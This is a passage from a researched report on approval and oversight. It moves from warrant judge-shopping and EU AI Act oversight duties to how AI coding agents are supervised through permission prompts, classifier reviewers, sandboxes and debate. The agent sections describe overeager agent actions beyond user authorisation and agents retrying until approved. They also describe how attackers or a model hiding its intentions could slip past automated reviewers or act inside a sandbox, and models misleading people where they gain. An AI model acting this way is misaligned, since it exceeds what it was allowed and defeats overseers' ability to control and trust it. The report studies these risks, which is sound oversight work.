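Prosecutors revised the application, and Facciola refused it again in April. In August Richard Roberts, the district's chief judge, reversed him and granted the warrant. Roberts considered the two-step procedure lawful and thought it impractical to make Apple's employees decide which emails mattered to a criminal investigation. He was probably right that this was impractical, since the employees knew how to search an account but not what the investigators knew about the case. Review by a more senior judge is useful because it produces a reasoned answer that others can use.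 But these proceedings are ex parte, so only the government can appeal at this stage, and it has no reason to appeal when a magistrate is too lenient.

Facciola also refused a similar warrant for a Gmail account in March 2014. This time prosecutors took the request to Paul Grewal, a magistrate judge in California, where Google has its headquarters. They told him about the refusal and attached Facciola's earlier opinion. In *Order Denying Application for a Search Warrant*, Grewal did not share Facciola's main objection, because he thought Google would have to guess which search terms to use. He still refused the warrant. The request had no date limit and no promise to return or destroy irrelevant data, and the government had "come west looking for a better result".

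In 2024 prosecutors who had been refused a warrant in California tried again in Washington. Autumn Spaeth, a magistrate judge in California, had refused to let them search the phone of Isabella DeLuca, a defendant in the January 6 Capitol riot cases. The phone was DeLuca's third since the riot, and Spaeth saw no probable cause to believe that it held evidence of offences from 2021. Within a week the government had moved the phone to Washington and applied to Magistrate Judge Michael Harvey, telling him that judges there had granted "hundreds, if not thousands" of similar warrants. In *In re the Search of One Digital Device* (2024), Harvey refused to consider what was in effect an appeal from a judge of equal rank. He had spoken to Spaeth, and her court was ready to hear a proper appeal.

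Other courts are more permissive. If one magistrate turns an officer down, the officer may generally submit the same application to another, according to the UNC School of Government's *Going Back to the Well, er, Magistrate*. In the leading case, *United States v. Pace* (1990), a federal appeals court reasoned that what matters is whether the judge who signs is neutral and has probable cause. If that judge gets it wrong, a later court can exclude the evidence. Harvey answered that this remedy has too many exceptions. In one case, officers made four attempts before three judges, and the appeals court still let prosecutors use the evidence.

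Letting applicants try again after a refusal weakens even a good check. Reviewer B, in the example at the start of this report, stops 60% of harmful requests. If an applicant can take a harmful request to three such reviewers, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, compared with 40% for a single reviewer.

It is unclear how often applicants do this. Both Harvey and the court in *Pace* found very few reported cases, but a case gets reported only if someone learns of the earlier refusal. In Utah, about 10% of first applications failed because a judge refused them or the officer withdrew them. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that roughly 70% of these were later approved, and that officers submitted one application seventeen times. The records do not name the judges who refused, so the figures don't show how many officers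 corrected a mistake and how many found an easier judge. Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter (1984), in *The Search Warrant Process*, note that earlier researchers suspected that judge-shopping weakened the review of warrants.

As a compromise, a Canadian ruling quoted in *Keeping Up Is Hard to Do* lets police apply again after a refusal, but says they should tell the second judge who refused the first application, when and why, and attach any written reasons. This leaves a way around a mistaken refusal. It also makes the judges' errors less independent, which is useful here because the second judge knows where to look for the problem. The arrangement depends on the police being honest about the first application.

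### What silence means

Any approval step needs a rule for requests that nobody answers, including requests from AI agents. American law has quite different rules for different acts.

| Act | If the approver does not answer | What can happen later |
|---|---|---|
| First tests of a new drug on people | The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application | The FDA can halt the trial |
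| Large merger | The companies may complete the deal when the waiting period ends, usually after 30 days | The government can sue to undo it |
| Search under a warrant | There is no warrant | The officer can apply again |
| Emergency intelligence surveillance | It may start with the Attorney General's approval, but must stop within seven days | If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected |

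The thirty-day rule for drug trials, which Congress wrote into law in 1997, prevents a slow regulator from holding up research indefinitely. An ethics board must still explicitly approve the trial, which reduces the risk of treating the regulator's silence as consent. However, in a survey by Baugh and colleagues, most board chairs took some assurance from the FDA's clearance, which in some cases may mean only that the FDA did not object within thirty days.

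Congress introduced the waiting period for mergers in 1976 because the government had often learned of deals too late and then spent years trying to separate companies that had already combined. Most mergers do not threaten competition, so the law lets them proceed unless officials act. Officials can extend the period by demanding more information, but they must go to court to block a merger, so the burden of acting stays with the government.

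The rule for warrants came from experience with the opposite default. Before American independence, British customs officers used general writs that, as Van Duizend and colleagues recount, let almost anyone search any house during the day, without an oath or a report afterwards. The Fourth Amendment then required a judge's consent for a warrant. But a strict default encourages applicants to avoid the approval step. In the study's seven cities, police carried out the vast majority of searches without a warrant, usually with the suspect's consent or during an arrest. Officers widely cited delay and inconvenience as reasons for not seeking a warrant.

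Emergency surveillance starts before the court rules because a suspect's conversation may be over by the time a judge has read the application. The Attorney General, who is not independent, briefly takes the judge's place, but must tell a judge of the surveillance court at the outset and apply for an order within seven days. The restriction on using the information gives the government a reason to start only surveillance it expects the court to approve, although agents will still remember what they heard.

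### Calculating the better default

These choices depend on how often requests are harmful and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an unexamined request is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful request goes ahead, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting the request through costs *pL* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusal is therefore the better default when

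*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *L*/*B* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If 2% of requests are harmful, the right-hand side is 0.98/0.02, or 49. If blocking a harmless request costs $1,000 in delay, refusal is better only if approving a harmful one would cost more than $49,000. At 10% the ratio falls to 9, and at 0.1% it rises to 999.

Defaults other than approval and refusal are possible. Suppose *p* is 2% and *L* is 60 times *B*, so refusal is slightly better than approval. The table shows the expected loss from 1,000 unanswered requests, in multiples of *B*.

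| Default | Loss from 20 harmful requests | Cost to 980 harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Refuse | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Approve, then undo 90% of any harm | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Approve a limited version, with 10% of the harm and 70% of the benefit | 120 | 294 | 414 |

Reversible approval looks best here, but the total leaves out the cost of monitoring and holds only if someone notices the harm in time. The NSA broke the court's rules with its alert list every day for more than two years before the government reported it, so a default that relied on undoing the harm would have worked poorly there. A limited approval, such as one with the conditions some judges put on cell-site simulators, doesn't depend on anyone noticing harm, as long as the agents obey the limits.

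Refusals can be reversible too. If the applicant can supply a missing fact and get an answer the next day, *B* may be a tenth of what it would be if the refusal were permanent, and the threshold at 2% falls from 49 to 4.9. Fogel's automatic postponement was also reversible. The state would lose something by the delay, but Morales would remain under sentence of death, whereas nobody could undo an agonising execution. Similarly, under the legal test Fogel applied, the greater the hardship a person faces, the less certain the court must be that the person will win.

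The formula is less useful when the two harms can't be measured in the same units, as with a prisoner's pain and a state's interest in carrying out its sentences. It also treats *p* as fixed, though the default itself can change it. Applicants who know that silence counts as approval have a reason to send their riskiest requests when the approver is busiest. If that doubled the share of harmful requests to 4%, the threshold would fall to 24, and a default of approval that was right at first could become wrong.

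## Laws that require competent people to oversee AI systems

Default rules matter most when nobody available can judge a request. The European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent that situation by requiring organisations to put competent people in charge of "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems count as high-risk because of their purpose, such as ranking job applicants or scoring credit, and others because they are part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

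### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 sets out the provider's part. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it are able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
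- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The list covers most of the four requirements for an effective overseer described at the start of this report, but not fitting intentions. It also doesn't generally require the system to wait for anyone's approval. A deployer could comply with Article 14 by having someone watch a system and intervene when something looks wrong.

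For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act does require approval: the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Reviewer B, from the earlier example, lets through 40% of harmful requests. If two such reviewers must both approve a request and their mistakes are independent, only 16% of harmful requests get through (0.4²), while the share of harmless requests they block rises from 2% to about 4%. But two officers comparing the same blurred image with the same lookalike will often make the same mistake. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the second check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

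The deployer's main duty, set out in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. Deployers must suspend a system and tell the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed.

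Under Article 26, police who use such a system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect must also ask a court or an administrative authority for permission, either beforehand or within 48 hours. This does not apply when they are first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data. The article sets no deadline for an answer and no rule for what happens if none comes. It also does not require the judge or official to understand facial recognition, although the police officers who oversee the system must be competent.

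### What changed in July 2026

These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

| Duty | Applies from |
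|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using a 2027 hiring system for years without having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act.

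The AI literacy rule in Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that the old duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. The change is reasonable for an office that uses AI to draft letters. Article 26(2) will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems, but until December 2027 an employer who uses AI to rank job applicants has only the weaker duty under the Act.

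The amendments may also help because the Commission, which already had to write guidelines on applying Article 14, must now cover Article 26 as well. It could use the guidelines to explain what "necessary competence" means.

### Human review under data-protection law

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to many of the same decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene.

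An organisation can avoid these limits by having a person make the decision, so it has a motive to pretend that someone does. European guidelines warn that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", a passage quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data-protection authority. Under the same guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, according to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* adds that the reviewer must actually use that power.

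In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to cases where a person acts on a machine's output. It held that a German agency's credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily in deciding whether to grant loans, even if a bank employee signed the refusal.

The Dutch authority published final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond the data that the algorithm used. This is demanding in practice, because a reviewer who sees only the score and the form that produced it has no basis for disagreeing. The wider Digital Omnibus package would also amend the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those changes were still under negotiation.

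### When nobody competent is available

If a small hospital or town council cannot find anyone competent to oversee a system, the result under the GDPR is fairly clear. A decision made with the system counts as solely automated, so the organisation may not make it unless one of the three exceptions applies.

The AI Act is less clear. Under Article 26, deployers "shall assign" competent people, which seems to mean that an organisation without any may not use the system. But the article does not state this, or whether a deployer must switch off a system when its only trained overseer resigns or falls ill. Judge Fogel's order in the Morales case, by contrast, set out what would happen if California found nobody qualified. A rule that named a fallback, such as a shared pool of overseers or a return to decisions without AI, would give deployers a reason to prepare for a vacancy.

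Deployers also decide for themselves who is competent, at least until someone challenges them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person could recognise a wrong answer.

### Green's critique

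Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, questioned this approach before the EU adopted the Act. Green (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required oversight to be "meaningful". He found evidence suggesting that people cannot do the overseeing that the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto the overseer.

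Several cases fit his account. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, describes an algorithm used in Poland from 2014 to 2019. It sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much help they got. Advisers at job centres could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to people on welfare, but they had targets for the number of notices they sent.

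These failures do not show that Article 26(2) is flawed. The Polish advisers lacked training, support and, in some offices, authority, all of which the article requires. The Australian staff had the power to stop the notices but also a reason not to, a problem that neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) mentions directly.

Green proposes that an agency be required to show that an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

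This moves approval from each decision to the adoption of the system, when there is more time and information. It also recreates the competence gap, because councillors and members of the public may be no better at judging an algorithm than the official using it. But they would be answering an easier question, since it takes less expertise to understand that staff caught four of twenty planted errors than to find the errors.

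The force of Green's critique depends on whether the algorithm would be used without human oversight. If an agency would use it anyway, an overseer who catches one error in five is better than none. If people accept the algorithm only because they are promised oversight, a weak overseer may do more harm than good. Legislators still rely on that promise. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, including a White House framework and state bills.

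### Whether people catch the errors

The largest recent experiment gives Green some support. The European Commission's research centre asked about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions, some alone and others with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated, and the other was designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the other, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. In interviews, they often put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

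The experiment does not show that the participants were careless. Someone who reviews one applicant at a time can hardly see that a system favours men, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. An analyst who compares those decisions in a spreadsheet could find it more easily than a conscientious manager with a single file. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. For gender bias, correcting the system achieved more than asking people to correct its output.

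Errors in single cases should be easier to catch, and expertise helps with them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. This supports the Act's demand for competence, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The study also included only a few highly experienced radiologists.

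Training has a mixed record. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed twenty hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for the others, so the training did not make them immune to bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much worse they might have done without the training. Their score is still somewhat encouraging, given the errors in the advice on half of the cases.

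Explanations of an AI system's output can make oversight worse. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, which EDPS cites, wrong recommendations did the most harm when they came with a simple explanation. A plausible explanation may reassure someone who would otherwise have checked the recommendation. This complicates Article 14's reliance on overseers to interpret outputs with whatever tools are available. An explanation is more useful if it gives the overseer something to verify, such as the line in a patient's record that the recommendation depends on.

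The evidence on time is weaker. EDPS cites a warning, from a study of decision aids mainly in aviation, that people are especially prone to accept a computer's answer when they are in a hurry. EDPS recommends giving overseers enough time for the kind of judgement they have to make, since confirming that a photograph shows a driver takes less time than deciding whether the driver has broken the law. But the magistrate's review in the Chatrie case suggests that extra time helps only overseers who know what to look for.

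### Losing the skill to oversee

An overseer who is competent when appointed may later lose that competence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others. The study compared only the examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

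Before the doctors began using the AI system, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate probably fell because the doctors had come to expect the system to point things out and searched less carefully without it.

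The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The doctors may have been busier, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Three months is also too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary lapse in attention. A doctor who always has the AI may still find more growths overall than one who never had it. The loss of skill matters mainly when the system is down or wrong, which is when an overseer has to take over.

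Ordinary records would rarely reveal such a decline in one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual significance level, a hospital would need about 820 examinations by the same doctor before the change and another 820 after it. A test with known answers, such as a set of recorded examinations in which specialists have already marked every growth, would be much quicker. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that organisations periodically test how their staff decide without the system, and rotate staff between tasks.

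### Testing overseers

Regulators will need a way to check whether an overseer is competent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes of testing, a checklist and an empirical test. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for instance, that the system has a stop button and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record which faulty outputs the overseers notice and whether they override them correctly.

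Checklists are cheap enough for small firms to use. But the doctors in Pakistan would have met a checklist item on training, and the Polish job centres could have met one on the power to override. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it did its best.

A test with planted errors, like the one for Reviewers A and B, needs a pass mark. Suppose a deployer plants 20 errors and requires an overseer to catch at least 16. Someone who catches 90% of errors on average would pass about 96% of the time, and someone who catches 60% would pass about 5% of the time. The test must also include correct outputs, because someone who rejected every output would catch all 20 errors.

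Such a test will probably overstate the overseer's ability. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs, a realistic test with 20 errors would need 20,000 outputs, which would take more than 330 hours to check at a minute each. Testers will therefore make errors more frequent than in normal work, and people tend to stay alert when errors are frequent. EDPS suggests planting errors in normal work at regular intervals, provided that they cannot harm anyone, and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. This spreads the testing over time and helps keep overseers attentive between real errors. However, the more errors an organisation plants, the less it learns about how people behave when errors are rare.

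Some kinds of error are hard to plant because people don't agree on the correct answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. A tester could still give overseers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and check whether their final decisions differ within each pair. This would test for one definition of fairness and could expose the kind of discrimination that the professionals in Italy and Germany let through.

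Empirical tests also need people who can design and interpret experiments. A result from a bank may not apply to a hospital, and a new version of the system or a change of staff can make the result out of date. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. It might be better to base that decision on the stakes, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer. A provider could run the expensive experiment once for each type of use, and each deployer could then give its own staff a short version.

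Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require tests of human oversight. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine while the Act was still a proposal, argued for them. The Commission could still recommend tests in its guidelines, and standards bodies could specify how to run them.

If overseers fail, the deployer may need to replace the system rather than the overseers. The EDPS checklist advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm. The checklist is for self-assessment by EU institutions and does not certify that they comply with the law.

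## People who approve the work of AI agents, and what helps them

The EDPS checklist's warning about frequent intervention applies to many AI agents. A coding agent asked to fix a bug reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Before an edit or a command, it shows the programmer the proposed action and waits for approval. An agent that shops or sends email can also ask the user for approval before it pays or sends a message. A user can receive hundreds of these requests in a working day.

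### How users answer

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accept nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. In a plan, the agent explains what it intends to do, while a permission prompt often contains only a line of code.

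Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 sessions that people make about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. The prompts therefore mostly concern decisions that users have handed over. The gap between plans and prompts may exaggerate the difference in attention, since users can reject a safe plan because they want a different one.

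Anthropic also ran a planted test of the kind that separates Reviewer A from Reviewer B. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Lower stakes do not explain the decline during sessions, unless the testers with long sessions were less careful to begin with.

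Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. However, the most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent needed missing context or a correction (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so the figures are little evidence of whether these users would catch a dangerous command.

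Many users also avoid some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written standing rules that let some commands run without asking. OpenAI, which makes a rival agent called Codex, found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

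### Handing routine requests to a classifier

Both companies now offer an automated reviewer in place of most prompts. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced that it would extend it to most Claude apps. The engineering post describes how it handles an action:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review, since the user can inspect and undo the edits later.
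2. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, an AI model with instructions to allow or block. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons about the action at length and decides again.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of what it has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and hostile instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it. But the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from, such as the number of the job the agent wants to cancel.

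| Anthropic's test | Quick answer alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic accepted that its classifier would miss more of these actions in exchange for far fewer false alarms. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. The appeals judges in the Patrick case faced a similar question, whether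 an order for phone-company data also covered a cell-site simulator.

A later version of the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands that Anthropic planted for its testers, far more than the testers caught. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

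OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from the company's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

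OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% of requests that users had already approved. This rate partly measures agreement with people who may have approved requests without checking them, so it is no better evidence of care than the same rate from a human reviewer. OpenAI's tests on invented dangerous cases are more useful. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of a set of attacks that used hidden instructions to hijack the agent.

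The main benefit of automated review is consistent scrutiny. Anthropic's classifier blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on, and a user who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to read them. Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

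Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command. The review also loses some independence, because the developer supplies both the agent and the reviewer, much as Boeing employed the people who approved its designs. The prospect of promotion can't influence a classifier, but it may share the agent's blind spots. Outside testers help with this. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can still mislead their reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

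### When nobody is there to answer

Under manual approval, silence counts as refusal because the agent waits for an answer, so a job meant to run overnight may stop at the first prompt. Automated review removes most of these stops but still needs a rule for the rest. Claude Code asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running without an interface, it shuts down because it can't ask anyone.

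These refusals cause little disruption, because the agent learns the reason at once and can usually try something else. But an agent that can keep trying may eventually get approval, as a prosecutor may by going from judge to judge. The limit on blocked actions is meant to prevent this. Codex likewise stops after repeated refusals. A user can also set Codex never to ask for approval, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* points out that the reviewer then has nothing to review.

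Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of these pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. These choices are closer to the plans that users scrutinise than to the commands that they approve with little scrutiny. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

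### Critiques and debate

A classifier takes over part of the approver's job, whereas researchers in scalable oversight try to help approvers judge AI work that they could not evaluate unaided. The simplest method is an AI-written critique. One model does the work, another lists specific faults in it, and a person checks each fault before deciding. Checking whether line 40 of a program fails when the list is empty is much easier than checking whether the whole program is correct.

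OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every code change its engineers propose. It tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms because people stop using a noisy tool, though this means the reviewer misses more faults. People who use an AI critique may also look only at the problems it raises. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people used an AI critique to rate a conference paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to prove much, but such close agreement is what one would expect if the critique had anchored their ratings.

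Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the approver two opposing advisers:

1. The researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two equally capable models.
2. The models argue for their answers and attack each other's over a fixed number of rounds.
3. A judge who knows less than either model reads the exchange, in some versions asks questions, and picks an answer.

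Researchers hope that in a debate, defending a false claim will be harder than exposing one. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, and in half of cases that answer is wrong.

The best-known experiments on debate date from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without one. When weaker AI models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tried a wider range of tasks, with AI judges only. Debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

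Two later experiments tested people who already held opinions on the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The AI advisers could cite reference sources. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

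| Share of human judges' answers that were correct | Before debate | After debate | Before a single adviser | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. The gains were modest. Judges in the second experiment went from below the 50% expected by chance to somewhat above it. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

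Debate also takes too long to use for hundreds of permission prompts a day, since Rahman's judges spent about eleven minutes on each task. It might suit a few important decisions, such as whether to approve a plan.

### When help misleads

A confident adviser who is wrong often talks people out of the right answer. In 140 sessions of Rahman's experiment, a judge whose first answer was right heard from a single adviser arguing for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judges kept to the right answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in earlier human experiments often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A second adviser arguing the other side has a reason to point that evidence out.

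But a single adviser is wrong half the time only because the researchers arrange it that way. Rahman's figures imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability *q*, judges would be right about 37 + 47*q* per cent of the time, which exceeds debate's 70% when *q* is above roughly 0.7. Current models are more accurate than that on many questions. This helps explain why *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested ways of assisting people who were judging a highly accurate model's answers, found no overall advantage over simply letting them talk to the model.

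The calculation assumes that people would treat a better adviser the same way, and that its mistakes are random. A model that is nearly always right, but misleads people on the few questions where it has something to gain, would look excellent on average, but its judges could do as badly on those questions as Rahman's judges did with a wrong adviser. Debate is more useful against such a model if its opponent is willing and able to expose it.

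Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gives mixed results. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels did not reliably help the AI judges either. When a panel's members were alike, those in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which gives some support to the rule that ethics boards must have members of varied backgrounds. Among human judges, a vote weighted by confidence or some other measure did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

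All these methods may become less effective as the models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger.

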